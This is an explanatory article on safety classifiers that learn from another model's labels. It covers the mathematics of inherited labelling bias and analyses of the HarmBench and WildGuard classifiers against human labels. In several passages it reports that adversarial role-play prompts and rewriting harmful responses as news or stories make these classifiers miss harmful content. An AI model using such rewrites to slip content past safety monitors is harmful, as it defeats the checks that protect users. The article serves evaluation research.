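# Safety classifiers trained on another model's labels, and the biases they inherit

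## Training a safety classifier on another model's labels

A safety classifier, which researchers also call a guard model, is a model that judges whether a text breaks a safety policy. The text may be a user's prompt to a chatbot or the chatbot's response. The policy sets out in writing what the operator forbids, such as threats, hate speech or help with building weapons. Operators block what the classifier flags or send it to a person for review. According to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), Llama Guard set the pattern in 2023, in which a language model takes a list of hazards along with the conversation, answers "safe" or "unsafe", and names the category violated.

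A safety classifier runs on every message, so it has to be cheap and fast. Large general models are neither. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) point out in *CoPE* that a call often costs cents, while large platforms make billions of moderation decisions a day, and that a model that takes more than 100 milliseconds cannot filter posts before they appear. Their classifier, CoPE, has 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about 1% the size of the largest models, and outputs only a single 0 or 1. Most current guards have between 1 and 9 billion parameters. Even these need a graphics processor, and take seconds per text on an ordinary one.

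Most small classifiers learn a policy from texts labeled with verdicts, and they need many of them. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports 1,227,290 training rows for one guard model. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* presents a model that reasons directly from a written policy, and notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it.

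People can supply these labels, but the work is slow and often distressing. In August 2023, OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* proposed using a large model to make the judgements, which would cut the time for developing a policy from months to hours. The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4* reported at the time that OpenAI then fine-tuned a smaller model on the large model's predictions and used the smaller one for daily moderation to save computing power. The large model is called the teacher, the small one is called the student, and training a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs is called distillation.

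The term "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). In one of the paper's experiments, a small network for reading handwritten digits made 146 test errors when trained normally, and 74 when it also learned to match the outputs of a larger network, which made 67. The test digits had true labels that did not come from the larger network, so these counts measured real mistakes. A developer who takes both the training labels and the test labels from the teacher model cannot measure real mistakes this way.

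### The pipeline

The developer first collects texts, which need no labels at this stage. Chakrabarti and colleagues drew theirs from open data repositories.

Next the developer writes a prompt that contains the policy and one of the texts, and asks the teacher for a verdict. Some models are built for this. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes one that takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. A general model can also be used. For the guard model in *GLiGuard* (2026), GPT-4.1 received each unsafe text with its safety label and picked one of 14 harm categories.

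The developer then stores each verdict with its text. A hard label is the verdict alone, safe or unsafe. A soft label is the teacher's probability for each verdict, for example 0.8 for unsafe and 0.2 for safe.

Many developers filter the labels before they use them. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) uses one large model to annotate the texts and a more capable one to check the annotations and discard the poor ones. Chakrabarti and colleagues ran a GPT-4-based labelling tool on the same texts twice, once with their policy and once with a paraphrase of it, and read only the texts on which the two runs disagreed. These filters catch mistakes that vary from one reading to the next. If both readings make the same mistake on a certain kind of text, the labels match and the filter misses the error.

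The developer then fine-tunes the student, using an algorithm that adjusts its parameters until its outputs fit the stored labels. The student now produces a number between 0 and 1 for any text, and the developer must choose a threshold above which a text counts as unsafe. HaloGuard 1.0 has a separate threshold for each of its labels, set on held-out data (texts not used in training).

The last step is a test on further held-out texts, where the origin of the labels matters most. People make reference labels without seeing the teacher's verdicts, so that both teacher and student can be scored against them. Labels from human annotators do not always meet this condition. For *PL-Guard* (2025), a Polish safety benchmark, three experienced annotators worked from labels that Llama Guard had already filled in. People who correct a draft tend to leave doubtful cases unchanged, which would favour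 Llama Guard, or a student trained on its labels, on such a test.

Several scores recur in this field, and each compares a classifier's verdicts with whatever labels the test set holds:

- The false positive rate is the share of safe texts that the classifier flags, and the false negative rate is the share of unsafe texts that it passes.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that are unsafe. Recall is the share of unsafe texts that the classifier flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either of them is low. On Chakrabarti and colleagues' test of sexual content, Llama Guard 3 had a precision of 100% and a recall of 43%, for an F1 of 60%.
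- Kappa is agreement after subtracting what chance would produce: (observed − chance) / (1 − chance). Two labellers who each call 90% of texts safe will agree on 82% of them by luck alone, so raw agreement flatters everyone when unsafe texts are rare.

The source of the test labels may have affected CoPE's results. On hate speech, CoPE scored an F1 of 91% on a test set labelled by the same process as its training data, and 84% on Ethos, a public benchmark. GPT-4o fell from 87% to 84%, while Llama Guard 3 rose from 74% to 83%. We would expect this pattern if the in-house labels favoured CoPE, but the two test sets also define hate speech differently, which could explain the shift equally well.

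### What the student converges to

The usual loss for training a classifier is cross-entropy. If s is the student's probability that a text is unsafe, the loss on that text is −log s when the teacher's label is "unsafe" and −log(1 − s) when it is "safe". The loss is large when the student assigns the teacher's label a probability near zero.

Now take all the texts that look alike to the student, and let q be the share of them that the teacher flags. The average loss over these texts is

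L(s) = −q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s).

The slope of the expected cross-entropy with respect to s is −q/s + (1 − q)/(1 − s), which is zero exactly when s = q. The curve bends upwards everywhere, so the loss is lowest at that point. The student that minimises cross-entropy on teacher labels therefore outputs q, which is P(teacher's label is "unsafe" given the text), as far as the student can estimate it from the text.

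Let p be the probability that a person would label the same text unsafe. By the same algebra, a student trained on human labels would output p. But L(s) does not contain p, so training does not push the student from q towards p. In *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, Olmin and Lindsten (2021) state the result for every strictly proper loss. These losses, which include cross-entropy, have their only minimum at the true probabilities of the labels in the data. If the labels are noisy, the minimum is at the probabilities of the noisy labels.

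Training on more teacher-labelled texts reduces the sampling error in the student's estimate of q, but it does not change the difference between q and p. In the terms of *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026), as the training set grows, the average loss on noisy labels converges to the expected noisy risk, which is a biased estimate of the risk on clean labels.

Real training doesn't follow the limit exactly. In *Student-Guided Teacher Distillation for Efficient LLM Task Routing* (2026), which is about sorting requests by task, not safety, one student matched its teacher on 153 of 200 test requests. After this student was trained on another 2,218 teacher-scored examples, it matched on 143. Ten requests is a small difference, and the extra examples were synthetic, so they may not have resembled the test requests. The derivation guarantees closer agreement with the teacher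 only when the new texts are of the same kind as those the student will face.

### A worked example: swearing among friends

Whether the gap between q and p does any harm depends on how the teacher's labelling errors are distributed across texts. Random errors are equally likely on any text, while systematic errors recur on a recognisable kind of text. Even if a teacher always gives the same verdict on the same text, its errors behave as random when nothing the student can detect predicts them.

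In a hypothetical set of 10,000 texts, 1,000 are harmless banter full of swearing. The teacher wrongly flags 600 of these and labels everything else correctly. If the student can recognise banter but cannot tell which banter texts the teacher flagged, its best estimate of the probability that the teacher flagged any one of them is 0.6. With a threshold of one half, it therefore flags all 1,000. The student disagrees with the teacher on 400 banter texts, but it disagrees with humans on all 1,000, compared with 600 for the teacher.

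If the same 600 errors are instead spread at random over the 10,000 texts, every kind of text gets a wrong label about 6% of the time. The majority label for each kind is still correct, and with enough data the student learns it. The student then makes almost no errors, and its labels differ from the teacher's on about 600 texts, the ones the teacher mislabeled.

To compute the other scores, suppose in addition that 2,000 of the 10,000 texts are truly unsafe.

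| | 600 errors, all in banter | 600 errors, spread at random |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher and humans agree | 94% | 94% |
| Student and teacher agree | 96% | 94% |
| Student and humans agree | 90% | nearly 100% |
| Student's F1 on teacher labels | 93% | 86% |
| Student's F1 on human labels | 80% | nearly 100% |
| Kappa, student and teacher | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Kappa, student and humans | 0.74 | nearly 1 |

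When the teacher model labels the test set, the worse student, which flags every joke, scores higher than the better one on agreement with the teacher, F1 and kappa. A developer who compared the two students on that test would release the worse one.

The student's errors on banter are an inherited bias, which is a systematic error that a student makes because its teacher made it, and would not have made if trained on human labels. The teacher's false positive rate on banter is 60% and the student's is 100%, while over all safe texts the rate rises only from 7.5% to 12.5%. Error overlap is one way to measure the connection between the two models' errors. It is the number of texts both models get wrong divided by the number that at least one gets wrong. Here it is 600 out of 1,000, or 0.6. If the errors were random, it would be close to zero.

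*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a formula for how often a classifier disagrees with noisy labels. If random error flips each label with probability η, a classifier with true error rate R disagrees with the labels at a rate of η + R(1 − 2η). As long as η is below one half, this rate grows with R, so the classifier that fits the noisy labels best is also the most accurate. With η = 0.06, a perfect student disagrees with the teacher on 6% of texts, and a student that wrongly flags all banter (R = 0.10) disagrees on 14.8%. If the teacher's errors are instead all in the banter, the perfect student still disagrees on 6%, but the student that flags all banter disagrees on only 4%, so training favors the less accurate student.

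Random labeling errors increase the amount of training data a developer needs. In the classical bound that Diochnos reproduces, the number of examples that suffices grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the error rate. By this bound, an error rate of 6% calls for about 1.3 times as many texts as clean labels would, and 40% calls for 25 times as many.

### The tipping point

In the banter example, the student's errors depend on whether the teacher flags more or less than half of the group. If the teacher had flagged 490 of the 1,000 texts, the student's best output would have been 0.49, so it would have passed them all and corrected all the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher had flagged 510, the student would have flagged all 1,000. Changing 20 of the 10,000 labels therefore takes the student from no errors to 1,000.

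Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, derive the same tipping point. With two classes and random errors, the best classifier withstands any error rate up to one half. When errors depend on the content of the example, a much lower overall rate can do damage, because the errors may fill one region and leave the rest clean. In their experiments on synthetic data, a small neural network lost substantial accuracy when 10% of the labels were wrong and the errors fell on examples far from the true boundary between classes. A teacher's overall accuracy, such as the 94% in the banter example, is therefore a poor guide to how much its errors will harm a classifier trained on its labels.

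A student that gives one verdict per group can at most nearly double its teacher's errors, because it gets a whole group wrong only when the teacher got more than half of it wrong. Diochnos describes a construction that comes close to this limit, in which an attacker corrupts slightly more than ε/2 of the labels, flipping a bare majority in each chosen region, and forces an error rate of at least ε. The arithmetic is the same without an attacker, and Diochnos notes elsewhere in the chapter that labels from a previously trained model may be wrong more than half the time on parts of the data.

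If people agree on whether a text is unsafe, the teacher's error rate must exceed one half to reverse the student's decision, but if they disagree, a lower rate can be enough. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) relates clean and noisy probabilities for two classes by q = (1 − e₀ − e₁)p + e₁. Here p is the clean probability that a text is unsafe, q is the probability that the teacher labels it unsafe, e₁ is the rate at which safe texts are labeled unsafe, and e₀ is the rate at which unsafe texts are labeled safe. Suppose 30% of people would call a kind of text unsafe, and the teacher wrongly flags 35% of the safe texts but misses no unsafe ones. Then q = 0.65 × 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.545. Because q is above one half, the student flags the whole group, against the judgment of most people, even though the teacher's error rate is well below one half.

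### What the student can detect

The student above could recognise banter but could not tell one kind from another. Suppose the teacher flags banter exactly when it contains a mock threat ("I'll kill you if you're late again"), and a larger student can detect mock threats. That student can separate the 600 texts with mock threats (q = 1) from the 400 without (q = 0). It agrees with the teacher on every text and with humans on 94%. It repeats the teacher's mistake of flagging the 600, but it does not flag the other 400 jokes, which the first student did.

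The effect reverses below the tipping point. If the teacher wrongly flags only 400 of the 1,000, the coarse student correctly passes all the banter, whereas the finer one learns to flag those 400. A more capable student therefore doesn't protect against inherited bias, and it may learn errors that a simpler one would have averaged away. Fine-tuning can reproduce the teacher's specific errors. In a speech recognition experiment, *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (2026) found the teacher's wrong words in 10% to 30% of the student's sampled transcripts before supervised fine-tuning and in more than 95% afterwards.

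A student can also be too limited for the quality of its teacher's labels to matter. Suppose 1,500 of the 2,000 unsafe texts are abuse with swearing in it, and the student detects swearing but cannot tell abuse from banter. Even with perfect human labels, 60% of the texts with swearing would be labelled unsafe, so the student would flag all of them. It would still wrongly flag banter, but because of its own limits rather than a bias inherited from the teacher. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between a misleading teacher and a student too constrained to absorb what the teacher provides. Both problems produce the same output, so telling them apart requires a comparison with a student trained on human labels.

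### Soft labels and a different threshold

Soft labels give the student more information than hard labels do. Hinton and colleagues observed that the small probabilities a teacher assigns to wrong answers reveal how it generalises. For example, a model is unlikely to mistake an image of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far more likely to make that mistake than to mistake the BMW for a carrot. In a yes-or-no safety task, the extra information is how unsure the teacher is. For texts the student cannot tell apart, a student trained on soft labels converges to the average of the teacher's probabilities, while one trained on hard labels converges to the share of those texts that the teacher labelled "unsafe".

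Soft labels can help or hurt with the banter. If the teacher gives 0.55 to the 600 texts it wrongly flags and 0.05 to the other 400, the average is 0.35 and the student passes all 1,000. Soft labels correct the error here because the teacher was unsure where it was wrong. If the teacher instead wrongly flags 400 texts at 0.95 and passes the other 600 at 0.30, the average is 0.56 and the student flags everything, whereas hard labels would have led it to pass everything. Soft labels help when the teacher is more confident where it is right than where it is wrong, which is why Fang and colleagues argue that a slightly less accurate teacher with better probabilities may be the better one to learn from.

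Human labels in the training mix have a more dependable effect. The standard distillation loss, as Fang and colleagues set it out, adds cross-entropy on the observed label to λ times the divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's. If the observed labels come from people, the student's best output is (p + λt)/(1 + λ), where p is the share of those labels that mark a given kind of text unsafe and t is the teacher's average probability that it is unsafe. When every label comes from the teacher, p drops out. For banter, p = 0 and t might be 0.6. With equal weights, the student outputs 0.3 and classifies the banter as safe, and the bias returns only if λ is above 5. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with considerably less weight on the true labels than on the teacher, so a developer who follows their recipe may well use a λ in that range.

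A mix of human and model labels may need relatively few human labels. In *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025) trained a 180-million-parameter classifier on 2,000 labelled prompts and a large unlabelled pool. It reached an F1 of 0.856, compared with 0.870 when all 77,000 prompts were labelled. However, the method labels the pool with the classifier's own confident predictions, so training can reinforce a bias the classifier already has.

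The easiest remedy is to change the threshold. The student trained on hard labels gives banter a score of 0.6 and clearly unsafe texts a score near 1. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 removes all 1,000 false alarms in this example without missing any of the clearly unsafe texts. Hinton and colleagues found something similar with a student trained without any examples of the digit 3. It misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, but only 14 after they adjusted its bias towards that digit. The remedy fails if the teacher flags nearly all banter, because the student then gives banter and real threats the same score.

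Thresholds also need care because label errors can distort a classifier's scores even when its verdicts stay the same. Olmin and Lindsten trained a small network on data with 20% of the labels flipped at random. It classified 98.4% of clean test examples correctly, against 99.2% for a network trained on clean data, but its probabilities were far less certain. If 6% of labels are wrong at random, a perfectly fitted student gives no text a score above 0.94, so a threshold of 0.95 would let every text through.

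The developer needs reference labels to find that 0.7 is the better threshold. On held-out texts with teacher labels, a threshold of 0.5 gives 96% agreement and 0.7 gives 94%, so the developer would keep 0.5. On held-out texts with reference labels, 0.5 scores 90% and 0.7 scores 100%.

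## The HarmBench classifier, trained to agree with GPT-4

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced 510 harmful requests for testing language models. They tested 33 models and needed a way to judge each response. GPT-4 could do this, but OpenAI might change or withdraw it, which would make later scores incomparable with earlier ones. They therefore fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on GPT-4's verdicts. According to the HarmBench model card, those verdicts came from GPT-4-0613.

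The classifier reads a request and a response and answers yes or no to whether the response is harmful. Researchers call a model in this role a judge. It rates one response at a time, unlike judges such as JudgeLM, which compare two. Its errors distort test results rather than block users' messages. Under its rules, a response counts as harmful if it clearly attempts to fulfill the request, even if its code has bugs. Vague or very short responses do not count, nor do responses that only discuss the request.

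GPT-4 and the HarmBench classifier are both old by now, but researchers still use the classifier. The Center for AI Safety's download page, *HarmBench Classifiers* (2024), showed 155,000 downloads for it in May 2026. The last update was in March 2024.

### Fifteen rounds of disagreements

Mazeika and colleagues had people label about 600 responses for the validation set. They then wrote GPT-4 prompts that included the annotators' instructions, and adjusted the prompts until GPT-4's verdicts agreed closely with the majority of the human labels.

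Training began with the Llama 2 chat model and an empty pool of examples. In each of 15 rounds, the developers generated 10,000 to 15,000 new responses with 10 to 20 chat models, and both GPT-4 and the current version of the classifier labeled them. The developers added only the responses that the two labeled differently to the pool, using GPT-4's labels. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Llama 2 on the whole pool. Agreement with GPT-4 and accuracy on the validation set both rose steadily over the rounds.

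This saves effort, because the student does not train on responses where it already matches the teacher. But it treats every disagreement with the teacher as the student's mistake. When the verdicts are yes or no, a disagreement means exactly one model is wrong. Let *a* be the number of responses that only the student gets wrong, and *b* the number that only the teacher gets wrong. All of them enter the pool with the teacher's label, so a share b/(a + b) of the new labels is wrong. Responses that both models get wrong never enter the pool, so nothing corrects those errors.

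Suppose the teacher is wrong on 700 of 10,000 responses, and an early student is wrong on 2,000, including 400 of the same ones. Then only the student is wrong on a = 1,600 responses, and only the teacher is wrong on b = 300. This makes 16% of the new labels wrong, compared with 7% of the teacher's labels overall. In a later round, the student might be wrong on 800 responses, with 500 errors shared. Then a = 300 and b = 200, and 40% of the new labels are wrong. Once the student is as accurate as its teacher, exactly half of the new labels are wrong, and a student that became more accurate than its teacher would receive mostly wrong labels. The early rounds can still improve the student a lot, as they did here, because most of the disagreements are then the student's own mistakes.

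Training on disagreements also undermines the protection that averaging gave in the banter example. There, the teacher wrongly flagged only 400 of the 1,000 jokes, and a student that could not tell the flagged jokes from the rest learned to pass them all. If that student trains only on disagreements, the pool receives the 400 wrong labels and none of the 600 correct ones, so the retrained student flags all the banter. The next round adds the 600 jokes that the teacher passed, and the student passes all the banter again. A student that can tell the jokes apart does not alternate like this, but it still learns the 400 errors.

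### How independent the validation set is

People labelled the validation set, but it is not fully independent of GPT-4. The developers tuned GPT-4's prompts on the same responses, so GPT-4 probably agrees with people more often on these than on new ones, and the classifier may inherit some of that advantage. The developers also used the classifier's own verdicts to choose the responses, balancing those it had flagged with those it hadn't, and they tracked accuracy on this set through all 15 rounds.

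Mazeika and colleagues compared the HarmBench classifier with GPT-4 and with four earlier methods: a search for refusal phrases (AdvBench), a small fine-tuned classifier (GPTFuzz), a prompted chat model (ChatGLM) and the first Llama Guard. Unlike standard requests, contextual requests come with a background text.

| Agreement with human labels | Standard requests | Contextual requests | All |
|---|---|---|---|
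| ChatGLM | 65.7% | 62.5% | 64.3% |
| Llama Guard | 68.4% | 64.0% | 66.9% |
| AdvBench | 71.1% | 67.5% | 69.9% |
| GPTFuzz | 77.4% | 71.5% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4, with an earlier prompt | 89.8% | 85.5% | 88.4% |
| HarmBench classifier | 94.5% | 90.5% | 93.2% |

The classifier scores almost five points higher than GPT-4 in this table, but GPT-4 was using a judging prompt from an earlier paper, not the tuned prompts that produced the classifier's training labels. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how often GPT-4 was wrong with the tuned prompts, or on which responses.

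The prompt can greatly affect accuracy. In one of Mazeika and colleagues' tests, each response was harmful but answered a different request from the one shown, so the correct verdict was always no. GPT-4 with the earlier prompt was right on 78.7% of these, and the student was right on 93.4%. On harmless paragraphs picked at random, GPT-4 was right every time and the student was right 98% of the time.

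### Errors on the validation set

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, June 2026) recalculated the classifier's scores on 596 of the validation responses and found a precision of 0.835, a recall of 0.974 and an accuracy of 90.1%. These figures imply that the classifier flagged 315 responses, of which 52 were harmless, and passed 281, of which 7 were harmful. Most of the errors are false alarms, so the classifier overstates how often models carry out harmful requests. On this set it counts 315 harmful responses, while people count 270.

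The high recall partly reflects how the developers chose the responses. In many tests, models refuse most requests, so the classifier passes far more responses than it flags. If it passed 900 responses for every 100 it flagged, and the error rates among passed and flagged responses stayed the same, it would catch about 83 harmful responses and miss about 22, for a recall of 79%.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *HarmMetric Eval*, measured an agreement of only 82.5% on the same validation set, perhaps because they used a different prompt or treated the contextual requests differently. Gao ran a compressed version of the classifier, but its verdicts matched the stored ones on 98.7% of responses, so compression explains little of the gap between 93% and 90%. Both recalculations show that the classifier makes errors, and Gao's figures show that these are mostly false positives. Neither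 included GPT-4's verdicts, so the errors could come from GPT-4 or from the classifier's failure to match it.

Mazeika and colleagues also fine-tuned a second classifier from Mistral 7B, a smaller model from another developer, on half of the same training pool. The main classifier made 41 errors and the second made 51. They shared 26 of the 66 distinct errors, an overlap of 0.39. If the errors were independent, we would expect them to share only three or four. (The paper also reports that the second classifier agreed with people 88.6% of the time, which would instead imply nearly 70 errors and an overlap of about 0.31.) Mazeika and colleagues took the 26 shared errors as a sign that the classifiers were distinct enough to use one during development and the other to score the final test.

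Inheritance would produce this same number, since both students learned from GPT-4's labels. But some responses are hard to judge, and two unrelated models would also tend to misjudge those. Separating the two explanations would require a comparable student trained on human labels, and nobody trained one here.

### Responses that GPT-4 also judged

The best evidence on where the errors come from is in *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), which tested GPT-4-0613 and the HarmBench classifier on the same human-labelled responses. The researchers collected 200 responses to attempts to get harmful content out of a model. Three experts labelled these responses and agreed about 95% of the time. The researchers also added 100 harmless examples that look like harmful ones.

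GPT-4 agreed with the human labels on 90.3% of the 300 items, and the HarmBench classifier agreed on 78.3%. GPT-4 had a false positive rate of 10.0% and a false negative rate of 9.1%, compared with 26.8% and 12.7% for the classifier. In Mazeika and colleagues' comparison, which used the same earlier prompt for GPT-4, the classifier had scored higher than GPT-4. GPT-4 scored about the same on both tests, while the classifier's score fell by 15 percentage points.

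The student made 65 errors and GPT-4 made 29, so at most 29 of the student's errors (45%) could match GPT-4's. The student made at least 36 errors on items that GPT-4 judged correctly. It therefore did not inherit most of its errors on this test from GPT-4, at least if GPT-4 would have judged the items similarly with the tuned prompts.

Chao and colleagues noticed that many of the HarmBench classifier's false alarms fell on the 100 harmless examples. This may be because it was trained only on responses to harmful requests, and so learned to detect only whether a response does what the request says. In that case, GPT-4's labels would be correct, and the choice of training texts would have caused these false alarms.

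Yang and colleagues offer a rougher comparison because they tested GPT-4o, a later model than the teacher. For each harmful request, they assembled four harmful responses and several kinds of harmless ones, and checked whether a judge rated all four harmful responses above a plain refusal. GPT-4o did so for 94.5% to 99.3% of requests, depending on which of four prompts it used, compared with 57.7% for the HarmBench classifier. The classifier often missed, for example, harmful responses that presented the content as a negative example for educational purposes. GPT-4o's better result suggests that the classifier did not inherit this weakness from GPT-4, although the classifier's rule against counting mere discussion may also have contributed.

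The pattern was different for empty promises, which are responses such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with nothing after them. HarmBench's rules exclude these as vague or very short. A judge that always gives the same verdict to the harmful responses and the empty promise scores 0.5 on this part of the test. The HarmBench classifier scored 0.299, and GPT-4o scored between 0.086 and 0.632. The classifier could thus have inherited a tendency to overrate empty promises from GPT-4. But ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, scored 0.100, so the error is not limited to GPT-4 and models trained on its labels. The classifier's score also falls whenever it misses one of the four harmful responses, so the score does not measure overrating alone.

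### New styles, newer models and other classifiers

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite 100 of the JailbreakBench responses, half of them harmful, in other styles. People relabelled the rewritten versions and agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time, so the change of style had almost no effect on human judgement.

Rewriting the harmful responses to read like news raised the classifier's false negative rate from 0.12 to 0.24, and rewriting them to read like stories raised it to 0.36. The test had 50 harmful responses, so the classifier missed 18 of them as stories, compared with 6 in their original form. Bullet points made little difference. This is a systematic error, but it is unknown whether the classifier inherited it from GPT-4, because GPT-4 did not judge the rewritten responses.

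Among the other classifiers in the test, the storytelling style raised the false negative rate by 0.20 for ShieldGemma and by 0.10 for WildGuard, which was also trained on GPT-4 labels, and lowered it slightly for Llama Guard 3. Training on GPT-4 labels therefore does not predict which classifiers the style affects most.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) tested four judges, including the HarmBench classifier, on responses from newer models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. They gathered 6,642 human labels and used them to select equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of one model's responses and 58% of another's, compared with the 50% it would have scored by flagging every response as harmful.

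These figures are much lower than we should expect in ordinary use. People labelled only responses that another automatic judge had flagged, and they found 22% of those harmful. That judge had therefore misclassified every harmless response in the test, and the test included few of the refusals that judges easily recognise. A classifier that leans towards flagging, as this one did on its validation set, will do badly on such a selection.

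Schwinn and colleagues also found that the four judges tended to fail together. Each did considerably worse than usual on responses that the other three all misjudged, and one was right on only 17% of them. The judges came from different developers, so this looks more like shared difficulty than a bias inherited from one teacher, but it doesn't rule out inheritance because GPT-4 was not among the judges. The finding means that a large overlap between two classifiers' errors is weak evidence that one teacher caused them.

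Agreement between classifiers is even harder to interpret when nobody has labelled the texts. In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (May 2026), Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues ran the classifiers of four benchmarks on the same model responses. On responses to HarmBench's requests, the HarmBench classifier's kappa was 0.384 with a classifier from a benchmark of refusals, 0.022 with a hate speech classifier and 0.006 with Perspective API, a service that scores toxic language. But the HarmBench classifier should flag a polite explanation of how to commit a crime, while a toxicity classifier should not. We would expect low kappas from classifiers that apply different policies, and without human labels these kappas are not evidence of error or inherited bias.

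## WildGuard and the models trained on its GPT-4 labels

*WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) released a safety classifier together with its training data. The HarmBench developers had not published the training data for their classifier. Developers have since trained many other classifiers on WildGuard's data, and therefore on GPT-4's labels.

WildGuard is a 7-billion-parameter model that classifies whether a user's prompt is harmful, whether the chatbot's response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. Refusal needs its own label because a harmless response can still be unhelpful. If a user asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), an answer and a refusal are both harmless, but only the answer helps the user.

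### How the training items were labelled

The training set has 86,759 items: 48,783 prompts alone and 37,976 prompts with a response. Most are synthetic. GPT-4 wrote harmful prompts on listed topics and harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request for the social security number of Captain Ahab from *Moby Dick*. An automated tool turned many of these into adversarial prompts, which disguise the request, for example as role play. Several language models then responded to the prompts, with an added instruction to comply or refuse.

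Each synthetic item therefore had an intended label from the start. GPT-4 also answered the three questions for each item, and Rao and colleagues recategorised the items where its answers differed from the intended label.

| Texts | Items | Source of the labels | Audited by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic prompts, about half with a response | 71,879 | Intended label, filtered with GPT-4's verdicts | A sample of 500 |
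| Extra items for response types that are hard to classify | 3,501 | Intended label (GPT-4 wrote the responses) | No |
| Prompts from real chatbot users | 1,888 | OpenAI's moderation service | No |
| Prompts that people wrote for older datasets | 9,491 | GPT-4 | No |

The paper calls the prompts from older datasets "annotator-written" because people wrote them, but GPT-4 assigned their harm labels. These prompts include 3,099 from Aegis, a dataset that already had harm labels from human annotators.

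OpenAI's moderation service looks like a poor labeller for the real users' prompts. Its F1 was only 25.4 on ToxicChat, a benchmark of such prompts, probably because it detects toxic language and many harmful requests are polite. The labels were still useful, since WildGuard's F1 on ToxicChat fell from 70.8 to 60.5 without these 1,888 items. Missing most harmful prompts does limited damage when such prompts are rare. In ToxicChat 13% of prompts are harmful, so if the users' prompts were similar, at most about 13% of those labelled harmless would be mislabelled.

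### The audit

To check GPT-4's labels, Rao and colleagues had people label 500 items and compared the majority vote with GPT-4's label. They separately used Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, to measure agreement among three annotators on WildGuard's test set.

| | Prompt harm | Response harm | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 agrees with the human majority (audit) | 92% | 82% | 95% |
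| Kappa among annotators (test set) | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Agreement between two annotators implied by that kappa | about 78% | about 86% | about 88% |

The bottom row converts kappa back into raw agreement. People judged 17% of the test responses harmful, so two annotators would agree on 72% of them by chance. A kappa of 0.50 then means they agreed on about 86%.

On prompt harm and refusal, GPT-4 agreed with the annotators' majority vote more often than two annotators agreed with each other. It agreed less often on response harm, even though a majority vote should be easier to match than one person's opinion. This comparison is rough because the audit and the test set contain different items. Still, GPT-4's 82% agreement on response harm is not high for this task. A labeller that called every response harmless would have matched the majority on 83% of the test set, and on perhaps 70% of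 the synthetic training pairs, where harmful responses are more common.

Some of the disagreement may arise because the annotators and GPT-4 were asked different questions. The annotators judged each response on its own, against a list of harmful content. GPT-4 was asked whether a response was harmful only if the response did not refuse. Under WildGuard's rules, a response that fulfils half of a request and declines the other half is a refusal. An annotator could call such a response harmful, but GPT-4 was not asked whether it was. A model trained on GPT-4's labels learns this difference in definitions as well as GPT-4's mistakes.

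### What an 18% disagreement can hide

If GPT-4 disagreed with people at the same 18% rate on all 35,642 synthetic pairs, it would have mislabelled about 6,400 responses, taking the human majority as correct. If these errors were spread evenly, they would mostly average out, like the random errors in the banter example. But the training set contains only about 4,500 responses in which a model was meant to comply with a disguised harmful request. GPT-4 could have labelled all of them harmless and still reached 82% agreement overall. The student would then have learned to label harmful responses as harmless when the request was disguised.

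GPT-4's errors were not that extreme, since WildGuard catches many such responses, but they were probably not spread evenly. On the test set, GPT-4's F1 for response harm was 81.3 on responses to plain prompts and 73.6 on responses to adversarial ones. WildGuard's fell further, from 81.5 to 68.4. As with the HarmBench classifiers' shared errors, WildGuard may have inherited GPT-4's weakness, or the responses to adversarial prompts may just be harder to classify. F1 also tends to fall when harmful responses are rarer. Rao and colleagues do not say which responses the audit disagreements fell on, and the audit was too small to measure disagreement on rare kinds of response. A kind that makes up 2% of the data would have supplied about ten of the 500 items.

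Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had six students relabel 1,275 difficult prompts from the training set without seeing the original labels. The new label differed for 27.5% of them. Labels changed from safe to harmful for 18.7% of adversarial prompts and 7.0% of plain ones, which suggests that the original labels often missed disguised harm. However, the kappa between students was only 0.55. If about half the prompts were harmful, two students would have disagreed on about 22%, so much of the 27.5% may come from ambiguous prompts rather than errors in the original labels.

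The way Ferrao and colleagues chose prompts would also miss errors that GPT-4 makes consistently. They trained three small classifiers on a tenth of the training set and picked prompts whose average score was between 0.35 and 0.65. This finds prompts of a kind that is labelled inconsistently. If GPT-4 consistently mislabels some kind of prompt, the classifiers would score it near 0 or 1, and the annotators would never see it.

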